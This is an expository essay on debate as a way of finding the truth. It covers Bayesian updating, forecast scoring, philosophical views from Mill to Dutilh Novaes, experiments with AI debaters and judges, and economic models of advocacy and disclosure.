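# Debate as a Method for Finding the Truth, and the Evidence on Argument Among Experts

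## What debate is and how its success can be measured

Debate is an exchange in which each side argues for an answer against an opponent, usually before a judge or an audience. Debaters may choose their sides or be assigned them. Courts, parliaments, school competitions and election broadcasters all use some form of debate. The political theorist Bernard Manin describes one from Athens in the fourth century BCE in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle* (2017). A citizen who wanted to replace a law had to defend the new version before a board of five hundred, and the city elected five other citizens to defend the old one.

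People also propose debate as a way to find out which side is right, a hope John Stuart Mill made famous. When a scientific controversy drags on, or two experts give the public opposite advice, someone may suggest that the two sides argue it out in front of witnesses. Whether this leads anyone to a true belief depends a good deal on who is meant to reach that belief. Several different procedures are also called debate.

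### Debate, deliberation and adversarial collaboration

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell give an everyday example of debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a paper about using debate to train AI systems. Two advisers argue about where a traveller should go on holiday, one for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first has no answer, and the traveller picks Bali. The traveller is the judge, meaning the person, panel or AI model that decides which side is right after hearing a debate. Debate is meant to inform the judge, not necessarily the advisers, so this one could have been useful even if both advisers had thought Bali the better choice from the start.

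Public debates often work in the same way. Manin points out that in the great assembly debates Thucydides describes, the speakers do not try to persuade each other and address only the assembly, which then votes. Unlike a trial judge, the assembly's members are deciding their own affairs and may have strong wishes about the answer, which matters for accuracy.

Deliberation is discussion in which participants look for an answer together and are free to change sides. A family planning the same holiday together is deliberating, and whoever first suggested Alaska may end up favouring Bali. The political theorist Simone Chambers, quoted on the social-science site Politika, requires participants to be "willing to revise preferences in light of discussion". The participants themselves are therefore the people who should learn. In *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, Shapiro (2017) writes that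 people who argue expect someone to win, whereas people who deliberate are searching for agreement. A jury trial contains both, since the lawyers debate and the jurors then deliberate. The word is used loosely, however, and Manin also applies it to the Athenian speeches.

An adversarial collaboration is a project in which people who disagree work together on a test or inquiry meant to resolve their dispute. For example, two cooks who disagree about whether expensive flour makes better bread might agree on a recipe, bake a loaf with each flour, and ask a neighbour to taste both without knowing which is which. Before baking, each cook names the result that would change their mind. The cooks themselves learn the most, though anyone who hears the result can learn from it too. Nobody has to judge which cook spoke better.

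### Four outcomes that people confuse

One measure of a debate's success is whether it makes the judge more accurate, which requires a question with a known answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, before and after showing them a short debate between two copies of an AI model. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic, so that they could see minds change in both directions.

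Others mean that the parties converged: the gap between their credences (the probabilities they give to a claim) narrowed, whether or not they moved toward the truth. Convergence can happen for reasons unrelated to the merits. Shapiro describes a juror with nothing better to do who holds out until the others give way because they want to go home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) notes more generally that argument can serve to coordinate a group's actions, and that the group's shared view need not be true for this purpose.

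The failure to converge is called entrenchment, which means holding a view as firmly as before, or more firmly, after hearing the case against it. Manin cites a well-known 1979 experiment in which psychologists gave the same documents about the death penalty to supporters and opponents, and each group came away more convinced of its original view. The subjects read documents and faced no opponent, so the experiment is more about how people take in mixed evidence than about debate.

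A third measure of success is whether a debater persuades the audience or judge, which is usually what debaters themselves care about. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), a study of AI debaters, measures persuasion and accuracy separately. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks that debater's answer, averaged over matches in which the two debaters swap sides. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer when two copies of the same debater face each other. A high win rate does not guarantee an accurate judge. If one debater wins every match and argues for the true answer in half of them, the judge is right half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

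Finally, debate may clarify the issues even if nobody changes sides. Manin thinks debate helps by reducing many possible policies to a choice that ordinary citizens can grasp, though he admits that this leaves things out. In *Better debates*, the blogger tsvibt (2023) argues that an opponent forces debaters to lay out their evidence and reasoning, and that debate shows listeners where another expert thinks a position is weak. But tsvibt also complains that debaters usually talk past each other and waste effort on claims that are not cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main dispute. Greater clarity is hard to quantify. If a debate changed neither side's view but left both able to name the one measurement that would, it would fail to produce convergence but still have been worth holding.

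### Credence and the weight of evidence

Credence is the usual scale for measuring how much a person should change their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. Belief updating is a change in credence after hearing an argument or seeing evidence.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence warrants. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

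odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The rule follows from the formula for the probability of H given E, which is P(H) × P(E if H is true) / P(E). Dividing this by the same formula for "not H" cancels P(E), which is useful because P(E) is often unknown.

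Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about whether a new bridge will open by June. Ann's credence is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and Ben's is 80%, or 4 to 1. They learn that the contractor has booked a road-painting crew for May. Both think the chance of a booking is 0.8 if the bridge will open by June and 0.2 if it won't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Ann's odds become 1 to 1, or 50%, and Ben's become 16 to 1, or about 94%.

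The gap between them has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 44, and both have moved in the same direction. Measured in odds, they are as far apart as before, because Ben's odds are still sixteen times Ann's. More evidence would bring their probabilities close together. After four independent items of the same strength in total, Ann would be at a little over 98% and Ben at 99.9%.

In this example Ann and Ben agree on how strong the booking is as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) notes that scientists often design experiments so that everyone can agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data, which leaves only the starting credences to disagree about. Ordinary disputes seldom have this kind of agreement. Ben may say that the booking shows the work is on time, and Ann may reply that this contractor always books painters early and cancels half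 of them. She is then arguing that the likelihood ratio is closer to 1, and much of debate consists of such arguments about the strength of evidence. A skilled advocate will produce some argument whichever side is right, so the existence of an argument has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Anything the judge learns must come from how good the argument is and how well it stands up to the reply.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

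Once the outcome of a question is known, one can score the credences that people gave beforehand. The standard measure comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything except their real opinion. Brier added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so scores ran from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. A common later version uses only one of the two squares and runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 1 for the worst.

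If the bridge opens on time, Ann's 20% forecast has an error of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and Ben's 80% forecast has an error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, for an average of 0.34. The table shows the average error before they talk and after several possible endings to their conversation.

| Credences of Ann and Ben | Average error if the bridge opens by June | Average error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% (before talking) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
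| Both 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Both 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% and 94% (after the evidence above) | 0.13 | 0.57 |

If Ben gives in to Ann and the bridge then opens, they agree completely, but their average error nearly doubles to 0.64. If they merely share the evidence about the road painters, they still disagree by 44 points but do better than if they had split the difference. Judging these results only by the gap between Ben and Ann would rank them in the wrong order.

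Splitting the difference lowers the average squared error from 0.34 to 0.25 whether or not the bridge opens, because squaring gives large misses extra weight. This gain requires no knowledge of bridges. When a study reports that a group's average score improved after discussion, the new score should therefore be compared with the score of a plain average of the members' first opinions. Only an improvement beyond that is evidence that the discussion helped.

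Carro and colleagues found that panels judging a debate can become less accurate when they reach agreement. They had panels of three copies of one AI model read a debate and then reach a consensus. The panels' majority verdict was right 49.0% of the time before they sought consensus, and the agreed verdict was right 44.0% of the time. Among panels in which most members had started from a true general belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Accuracy barely changed among people who discussed a debate in small groups, with 63.0% right before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

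### Questions whose answer nobody knows

All of this scoring requires someone to know the answer, but debate is most attractive when no one does. Irving and Askell point out that people would like to use debate where there is no other source of truth, but that without one they can't tell whether the debate produced the right answer. A debate over the origin of COVID-19, for example, can have a declared winner even though the correct answer isn't known.

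Irving and Askell propose starting with questions whose answer the experimenter knows and the judge does not. The false answer must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts; a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be pointless. The debaters' skill also matters. If an experimenter picks debaters at random and the honest ones win, it may only be because the others had not yet learned to lie well. A method that succeeds on settled questions may also fail on open ones, where the evidence is thinner and the experts may be wrong.

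Researchers can also wait for events to settle a question. They can record people's forecasts about elections or prices before and after a debate, then score both sets once the outcomes are known. This tests debate on questions that were uncertain at the time, but it is slow. It also requires many questions, because a single outcome is weak evidence about anyone's judgment. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance to an event that happened may have been reasonable. The method doesn't work for some disputes, particularly those about values, because no outcome will settle them.

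When neither option is available, researchers measure opinions before and after the argument and report how far they moved. Shapiro notes that critics of Deliberative Polls, in which organisers survey a group of citizens, let them discuss an issue, and survey them again, have asked whether the new views are improvements or simply changes. The measure is more informative when the question has a known answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) applied it to factual claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. It reports a correlation of 0.41 between judges' final opinions and the facts after a debate, against 0.20 after consultancy, the comparison condition in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed.

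The evidence varies widely in kind and strength. Philosophical arguments can explain why, and under what conditions, hearing the other side should help, but not how often those conditions hold. Mathematical models show what would follow if debaters and judges obeyed stated rules. Controlled experiments come closest to showing cause and effect, but only on questions that were convenient for the experimenter. They have studied groups solving problems, AI systems arguing before a judge, and opposing expert witnesses. Records of peer review and published criticism show how scientists behave when their own work is at stake, but without a control group. Experiments that rivals design together show whether people accept a result they agreed in advance to respect. Studies of forecasters and experts who argued at length about AI risk measure how much their probability estimates changed on questions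 that may take decades to resolve. Audience votes at public debates measure persuasion, case histories trace how particular disputes ended, and surveys of philosophers indicate whether long argument has brought the profession closer to agreement.

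## Philosophical arguments for and against adversarial argument

### Mill's case for hearing the other side

The best-known case for hearing both sides is in the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill was arguing against the suppression of unpopular opinions, whether by law or social pressure, and he said little about staged debates. But most of his reasons concern how hearing opposition affects people's beliefs, so they apply to debate as well.

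Mill's first premise is that the silenced opinion may be true. People who ban an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as a guarantee that they are right. Mill considers the objection that governments raise taxes and fight wars on fallible judgment, and so may also suppress ideas they think dangerous. He answers that relying on a belief because nobody has refuted it is very different from assuming it is true in order to stop anyone from trying. People have reason to trust a belief that has survived open criticism, so a government that bans the criticism removes its own grounds for confidence.

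The second premise covers the case Mill thought most common, in which each side has part of the truth. His example is Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when nearly every educated person admired it. Mill thought the admirers were nearer the truth overall, but Rousseau saw costs of artificial society that they had missed, and it took an exaggerated attack to make them notice. A judge who had to pick one side would have rejected part of the truth either way.

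Finally, Mill argues that even if the accepted view is entirely true, people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the reasons for it, and may eventually forget what it means. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he writes. He thinks a teacher's summary of the opposing view is not enough, and wants people to hear it from those who believe it and will do their utmost to defend it. He makes an exception for geometry, where a student can understand a theorem by following the proof, without hearing from anyone who denies it. On this argument, a debate could improve people's understanding of a view without changing how confident they are in it.

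Debate can make beliefs more accurate only if people who hear both sides can also tell which case is better. Mill says that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people are incapable of judging for every one who is capable. He relies on people's ability to correct their mistakes over time, through both discussion and experience. He also concedes that free discussion often makes committed partisans worse, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. He thinks the person who benefits is the "calmer and more disinterested bystander", so his hopes rest much more on those who judge a debate than on those who take part in it.

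### Popper and Kitcher on rivalry in science

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that inquiry could be objective even if no individual was. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he imagines a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories on his island and writes papers whose results happen to match those of real science. Popper denies that Crusoe is doing science in the full sense, because nobody else has checked his work or can point out the prejudices he cannot see in himself. Real scientists are just as prejudiced, but they take part in what Popper called "friendly-hostile co-operation". They publish their claims in a form that rivals can test, and the rivals have a strong motive to look for mistakes.

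Popper's argument depends on the critics having different prejudices. If everyone in a field shares a blind spot, they can criticise one another for decades without finding it. He also had in mind criticism backed by repeatable experiments. Two experts debating on a stage for an evening cannot check each other this way, so his argument gives less support to debates of that kind.

Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community can gain when its members back rival theories, even if one theory looks better to all of them. Suppose ten chemists want to find a molecule's structure and have two methods to choose from, only one of which can work. If all ten use the more promising method, they have a 60% chance of success. If they split evenly, the five using that method have a 50% chance and the five using the other have a 30% chance,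 so the chance that somebody succeeds rises to 80%. But if each chemist picked the method that looked better, nobody would work on the other one.

Kitcher suggested that ambition can solve this problem. Suppose the discoverer gets all the credit, and each of ten chemists using the popular method has a 6% chance of making the discovery. If a chemist working alone on the neglected method would have a 10% chance, one of the ten could improve their chance of getting the credit by switching. A desire for fame can thus bring the group closer to a sensible division of labour, even though it looks like a distraction from the truth.

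The chemist who switches does not have to believe that the neglected method is better, and none of the chemists in the example argue with each other. Kitcher's reasoning supports continuing rival lines of research, but it doesn't show that the rivals should debate each other. A debate that persuaded all ten chemists to settle on one method early could do harm.

### Does truth win in open competition?

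According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, few scholars now think that open debate inevitably leads to the truth, and Mill probably didn't think so either. In *On Liberty* he calls it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution. He says the authorities put down the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther. The only real advantage he grants to truth is that people keep rediscovering it, until it reappears at a lucky moment. People often remember his argument as a claim about a "marketplace of ideas", in which ideas compete and the true ones win, but that image owes more to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who used it in a Supreme Court dissent in 1919.

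Mill was writing there about persecution, and truth might do better where nobody interferes. Alvin Goldman and James Cox examined this possibility in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), testing the thesis that people would end up with more true beliefs if market forces alone regulated speech. Their main objection is that an efficient market need not promote true beliefs. Sellers supply what buyers want and will pay for, and under ideal conditions the outcome is efficient, meaning that no change could benefit one person without harming another. If newspaper readers prefer horoscopes to accurate statistics, an efficient market will supply horoscopes.

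Real markets also fall short of the ideal. Goldman and Cox point out that people buy information without knowing what it will be, and may be unable to tell afterwards whether it is true. A reader may believe a false report for life, whereas the buyer of a bad used car usually finds out within months. They cite the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars, which showed that when buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, they offer a middling price and the owners of good cars withdraw from the market. Careful reporting could suffer in the same way if readers cannot tell it from careless reporting that costs less to produce. *The Worst Test of Truth*, a law review article on the marketplace metaphor, adds that fraud and securities laws already assume that markets are bad at identifying the truth, which is why lawmakers regulate information more heavily in those areas than elsewhere.

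These objections are weaker against debate before an appointed judge. A juror cannot leave during the defence's case to listen to something more enjoyable. American federal courts also restrict what each side may present, and a judge can exclude even relevant evidence if it is too likely to mislead the jury. Goldman and Cox themselves treat the courtroom as a different institution from the market. A public debate falls between the two, since the audience must sit through both speakers but may have come to be entertained or to cheer for one of them.

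### The argumentative theory of reasoning

Whether a judge can tell a good argument from a bad one is partly a question for psychology. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber are fairly optimistic in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They propose that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could exchange arguments, and only secondarily to help solitary thinkers correct their own mistakes. People would learn very little if they believed nothing they were told, but others may be mistaken or dishonest, so believing everything would make them easy to exploit. Argument helps because a speaker whom the listener does not trust can show that a claim follows from things the listener already accepts, and the listener can check whether it does.

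If they are right, people should reason differently when speaking than when listening. A speaker wants to persuade, and so should show confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes or interpret evidence in its favour. A listener who only wants to be well informed has no such motive and should judge arguments more fairly.

Mercier and Sperber support the claim about speakers with an experiment in which people had to work out how to test a rule of the form "all members of group A are Y". When the rule was an unflattering stereotype about the participants' own group, more than half found the correct test, compared with fewer than one in five in the other conditions. People could look for counterexamples when they wanted the rule to be false. For the claim about listeners, they cite a study in which students heard arguments for a compulsory final exam. Students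 who would have had to take the exam were much more swayed by strong arguments, such as data on admissions to graduate schools, than by weak ones, such as a quotation from a single graduate student.

On this view, bias can help a group divide the work of inquiry. Suppose three engineers each favour a different explanation for a failed pump. Each could study all three explanations impartially, or each could build the best case for one and let the others attack it. Mercier and Sperber think the second approach is more efficient, provided that the engineers want the right answer and give way to good arguments. The idea resembles Kitcher's, except that here the rivals have to meet. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* similarly concludes from research on groups, some of it using logic problems, that discussion improves performance when members have common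 incentives but disagree.

When people already agree, the same bias does harm, because each person adds reasons for the shared view and nobody challenges those reasons. Mercier and Hélène Landemore, in *Reasoning is for arguing*, use this to explain polarization, in which people's opinions grow more extreme after they think alone or talk with like-minded people. The theory also gives little support to televised political debates. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber called presidential debates unrepresentative of ordinary argument, because the candidates are trying to appeal to the audience rather than convince each other.

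### Mercier's predictions for experts

Mercier extended the theory to experts in 2011. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Moti Mizrahi cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices. Because experts know more, they can also more easily find support for whatever they already believe.

Mercier argues that the outcome depends on how good the arguments in the field can be. A mathematician who tries to defend a false theorem will eventually reach a step that does not work, but a commentator who predicts a country's politics twenty years ahead can always find another historical parallel. Where strong arguments are scarce, Mercier expects experts to become polarized and overconfident. He expects discussion with colleagues who genuinely disagree to help experts even more than it helps other people. If the colleagues already agree, he expects discussion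 to polarize them. *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning* (2014) applies the same reasoning to science, arguing that researchers check their own reasons only cursorily but can judge other people's well.

Lay listeners often cannot assess a technical argument, so they judge it by how much they trust the speaker and whether the claim fits what they already believe. Mercier expects poor results when listeners have only brief contact with the expert, or when they hold strong opinions before they watch experts debate. A single public debate on a controversial subject is likely to meet both conditions.

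### Objections to the theory

Some well-known experiments seem to conflict with the claim that people judge other people's arguments fairly. In the 1979 death penalty experiment, participants read two studies with almost identical methods and opposite conclusions, and consistently rated the one that contradicted their own view as much more poorly conducted. Mercier and Sperber reply that these participants already had an opinion, so they produced counterarguments instead of really evaluating the studies. Their theory predicts bias when people produce arguments.

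This may be a correct account of what the participants were doing, but if having an opinion is enough to turn a listener into an advocate, fair evaluation will be rare where people need it most. In most disputes that anybody wants to settle, the parties and many of the listeners already have opinions. The reply also makes the theory harder to test, because a defender could reclassify any biased judgment as the production of arguments. Mercier and Sperber themselves cite research on politics in which the most knowledgeable people polarized most easily, since they could think of more counterarguments. That fits Mercier's prediction about experts, but it gives less reason to hope that experts will settle political questions by arguing.

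Researchers disagree about how common such resistance is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research in which people reject arguments that threaten beliefs central to their identity, but it also cites a critique of that research by the political scientist Alexander Coppock. It adds that good arguments do persuade people in laboratory settings.

Others doubt the evolutionary story, since someone tracking an animal or planning food for the winter also has to weigh reasons, with nobody to persuade. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning has other benefits and claim only that argument is its main function. They compare it to the human foot, which is good enough for running but better adapted to walking. The value of debate depends less on how reasoning evolved than on whether people judge others' arguments better than their own. Some of the theory's best evidence on that point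 comes from logic problems, where a person who sees the answer can demonstrate it to everybody else, which is rarely possible with disputed questions in history or economics.

### Critics of the adversary method

The arguments so far treat opposition as useful if people can manage its side effects. In 1983 the philosopher Janice Moulton objected to what she called the adversary method, the assumption that the best way to test a philosophical claim is to expose it to the strongest possible opposition. She argued that philosophers who work this way tend to mistake aggression for competence, and that this particularly harms women because people are less willing to accept aggression from them.

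Her other complaint is that the method suits only some kinds of question. A single counterexample can refute the claim that lying is always wrong, but it cannot show whether one whole approach to ethics is more illuminating than another. Philosophers who rely on counterexamples therefore tend to focus on narrow claims that can be attacked one at a time. Aggression can also reduce accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that knowledgeable participants may fall silent when more aggressive ones dominate, in which case a judge never hears what they know.

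The philosopher Trudy Govier distinguished opposition from aggression in *The Philosophy of Argument* (1999). A person who argues that a bridge will open late must think that those who expect it on time are mistaken, and to that extent opposes them. Govier called this minimal adversariality and thought that it came with any disagreement. She called insults, hostility and refusal to listen ancillary adversariality, and people can argue without them. If Govier is right, much of Moulton's complaint about aggression is a case for arguing more politely. Moulton's point about narrow claims still stands, because being polite doesn't make counterexamples any more useful for assessing a whole system of ideas.

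Sharon Bailin and Mark Battersby, who write on critical thinking, would change the procedure of argument as well as its manners. They want people to begin with a question, gather the arguments on every side, and weigh them against one another to reach a reasoned judgment. People can do this without opposing each other, even though the arguments conflict. A hospital committee choosing between two treatments could ask every member to list the merits and risks of both, without assigning anyone to defend either. Mercier and Sperber would worry that the lists will be superficial, because people search hardest for arguments when they have something to defend. Mill would add that someone who believes in a treatment will make a better case for it than someone who lists its merits only because they were asked to.

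Catarina Dutilh Novaes, another philosopher of argument, replies that an argument should be adversarial in proportion to the conflict that existed between the parties before it began. She counts people as adversaries when they actively pursue incompatible interests. A landlord and a tenant who both want the deposit are adversaries, but two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis are not if both want the patient to recover, however sharply they criticise each other. Too much adversariality spoils a shared inquiry, but too little can help the stronger party, who may dismiss a justified complaint by objecting to its tone.

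Scientists fit both descriptions, since they share the aim of advancing knowledge but compete for jobs, grants and credit. Dutilh Novaes wants scientific institutions to keep the competition from interfering with the shared aim. She doubts that individual vices reliably produce a healthy system, though she does not claim to have refuted the idea. Kitcher's ambitious chemists may be a case in which they do. Dutilh Novaes's rule is also partly about fairness. A tenant may be entitled to argue forcefully even if a calmer exchange would give the judge a more accurate picture.

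### Predictions that could separate these views

Some of these disagreements can be tested. Mill expected bystanders to gain from a clash of opinions and partisans to gain little or even get worse. Mercier and Sperber expect the arguers to improve, as long as they disagree and want the right answer. An experimenter could compare how much debaters and listeners gain in accuracy from the same debate.

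Mill and Mercier also differ on where argument is most useful. Mill thought that opposition mattered least in mathematics and most in morals, religion and politics, where there are serious reasons on both sides. Mercier's theory implies that argument should improve accuracy most when somebody can produce a decisive argument, and mathematics is the clearest example. Both could be right if people most need to hear the other side on contested subjects, even though hearing it helps least there.

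Mill's insistence on sincere opponents suggests that a real dissenter should do more good than someone assigned to play the part, although he thought an invented opponent was better than none. Researchers can compare the two, and can also give the same question to groups told to argue to win and groups told to inquire together. Bailin and Battersby's position implies that the inquirers should do better. Govier's distinction suggests that polite opponents might do just as well. Dutilh Novaes would expect the result to depend on whether the members' interests already conflicted.

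If Goldman and Cox's objection is right, an audience's motives should affect how much it learns. Listeners who are paid for correct answers should learn more from the same debate than listeners who are there to enjoy themselves, at least when they can check what they hear. Testing Kitcher's argument requires measuring the progress of the whole community. Ten scientists who never change their minds may still find the answer sooner than ten who quickly agree, and a study that recorded only changes of opinion would not detect this.

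## Mathematical models of debate

Mill's calm bystander and Mercier and Sperber's arguers differ in what they know and want. Anyone who builds a mathematical model of debate must state exactly what each person knows and wants, and can then prove what follows. The proofs are not in doubt, but how well their results apply to a real dispute depends on how closely it matches their assumptions.

### Why honest reasoners should agree

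In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes lasting disagreement surprising. Suppose Ann and Ben have a common prior, meaning Ann's credence in each possibility was the same as Ben's before either of them learned anything. They then receive different private information and update by Bayes' rule. If their new credences in some claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

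The proof starts with M, which stands for everything that is common knowledge between Ann and Ben. Suppose Ann's credence is 30%. Because her credence is common knowledge, it must be 30% whatever private information she might hold that is consistent with M. The probability of the claim given M alone is the average of her credences across these possibilities, so it is also 30%. By the same reasoning, Ben's credence must equal the probability of the claim given M, so it is 30% too.

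John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that people can reach this point by taking turns announcing their credences. Suppose a friend draws a ball numbered from 1 to 9 and asks whether the number is 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether it is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, is in 5–8, or is 9. The ball is number 1.

Ann knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she says one third. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he says one half. Ann says one third again. Ben learns from her repeated answer that the ball is not number 4, because if it were, his previous answer would have made her certain of it. He therefore changes his answer to one third.

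People can reach this kind of agreement without using all the information they have. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, Ann sees one and Ben sees the other, and the question is whether the coins match. Each says the probability is 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known the answer. People can therefore learn much more by exchanging reasons than by exchanging only opinions.

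The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two people can bring their credences within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much private information they have. For a gap of ten percentage points and a 90% chance of success, that is on the order of a thousand messages. Working out what each message implies could take an impractical amount of computation.

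Real experts sometimes exchange opinions for decades and still disagree. The common prior is the assumption most likely to fail. If Ann has always thought that public works run late and Ben has always thought that they finish on time, and neither view rests on information the other person lacks, the theorem does not apply to them. Ann also has little reason to move toward Ben's estimate if she suspects that he misreads evidence or does not say what he really thinks.

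People may also dislike changing their minds. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, modelled two debaters who hold yes-or-no views on several propositions. An argument of the form "p, therefore q" rules out every combination of views in which p is true and q is false. A debater who holds such a combination moves to the nearest one that survives. At the end, each debater's payoff is

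w × (number of true beliefs) − (number of changes of mind)

where w is the weight that the debater gives to truth. Pairs in which at least one debater argues boldly, from premises that somebody accepts to a conclusion the same person rejects, tend to end with the most true beliefs. But bold arguments force people to revise their views often, so each debater may prefer a milder strategy, and both can end up worse off. Handfield and colleagues found that raising w sometimes made the joint result less accurate. Bold arguing also did worse in long debates if the debaters occasionally accepted invalid arguments, because an invalid argument can rule out the truth for good.

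### Parties who can hide facts but cannot forge them

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when a judge can learn the truth from advocates who want a particular verdict regardless of what is true. In their model, a party can withhold facts but cannot forge them.

Suppose a factory owner who wants permission to expand has measured the factory's noise on a scale from 1 (quiet) to 10 (loud), and can either show the reading to a judge or withhold it. If the judge assumed that a withheld reading was average, about 5.5, every owner with a reading of 5 or less would show it. Withheld readings would then range from 6 to 10 and average 8, so owners with a 6 or a 7 would show theirs too. The same reasoning repeats until only an owner with a 10 has no reason to show the reading, so the judge can infer that a withheld reading is a 10. A judge who assumes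 the worst about any missing information therefore learns everything from one interested party, without a debate.

To draw a conclusion from the owner's silence, the judge has to know that the owner took a measurement and which result the owner would prefer. A credulous judge, who draws no conclusion from silence, learns only what somebody says. This judge can benefit from hearing an opponent, because when two parties want opposite verdicts, one of them always has a reason to correct a mistake. Suppose the owner shows only some flattering readings, and the judge is about to approve an expansion that the full record would not justify. The neighbours would gain from a refusal, so they produce the missing readings.

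Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties is generally not enough to lead an unsophisticated or poorly informed judge to the truth unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If two factories both want a lax noise limit, neither will present readings that support a stricter one. The judge must also be able to check what the parties present, and have enough time and attention to take it in. In a televised debate between experts, the parties may be opposed, but viewers may be unable to check their claims and have too little time to absorb them.

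Vaccari (2023) weakened the requirement that claims be checkable by letting parties misreport, but with a reduced payoff if they did. The outcomes that were best for the judge then required the judge to believe, implausibly, that an unexpected report meant one party had deliberately damaged its own case.

Silence is also harder to interpret when a party may have nothing to show. An owner with a bad reading can then pretend that nobody took one. Cross-examination might expose the pretence, but Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, found that it can make verdicts worse. In their model, a plaintiff has one inconclusive piece of evidence and sometimes a second, decisive piece, which the plaintiff can withhold. The defendant's lawyer asks questions meant to suggest that evidence is missing, and these sometimes make an honest plaintiff look dishonest.

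In a simple model where only the plaintiff could gather evidence, cross-examination did not change the chance of a wrong verdict for any given evidence. It replaced some mistakes in the plaintiff's favour with mistakes in the defendant's. But plaintiffs who expected cross-examination had less to gain from looking for evidence, so courts ended up less informed. Letting the plaintiff's lawyer ask further questions afterwards reduced errors for any given evidence, but plaintiffs were still somewhat discouraged from looking for evidence.

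### Paid advocates and neutral investigators

In the models so far, the parties either already have their evidence or search for it mainly to win. A decision-maker could instead hire somebody neutral to look for evidence on both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to hire two partisans, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains and extends this reasoning.

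Suppose a city can widen a bridge, close it or leave it alone. The city cannot observe how hard anyone searches for evidence, so it must base pay on the final decision. If it hires one investigator and pays her only if it widens or closes the bridge, she will stop searching once she has found a reason to widen it, because a reason to close it would cancel the first, the city would leave the bridge alone, and she would not be paid. If the city instead pays her for leaving the bridge alone, she can collect the money without searching at all.

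The city can avoid this by hiring two advocates and paying one only if the city widens the bridge and the other only if the city closes it. Suppose each search costs K and finds evidence with probability x. If both search, each advocate wins with probability x(1 − x), the chance of finding evidence when the rival finds none. A payment of K/[x(1 − x)] for winning therefore just covers the cost of a search on average. If a search costs $100 and succeeds half the time, the city must offer $400, which each advocate earns one time in four.

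Beniers and colleagues found that the city can pay less if the advocates search in turn. When both search at once over a long period and one finds evidence early, the other can at best preserve the status quo. The city must reward that outcome to keep the second search going, and it will sometimes pay an advocate who did nothing. If the second advocate starts after the first has finished, the city can set the second reward based on what the first one found, but the decision takes longer. Both versions assume that the advocates present genuine evidence and cannot shade it, although shading is the usual worry about hired experts.

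In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compared an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. He found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one side when the evidence looks inconclusive.

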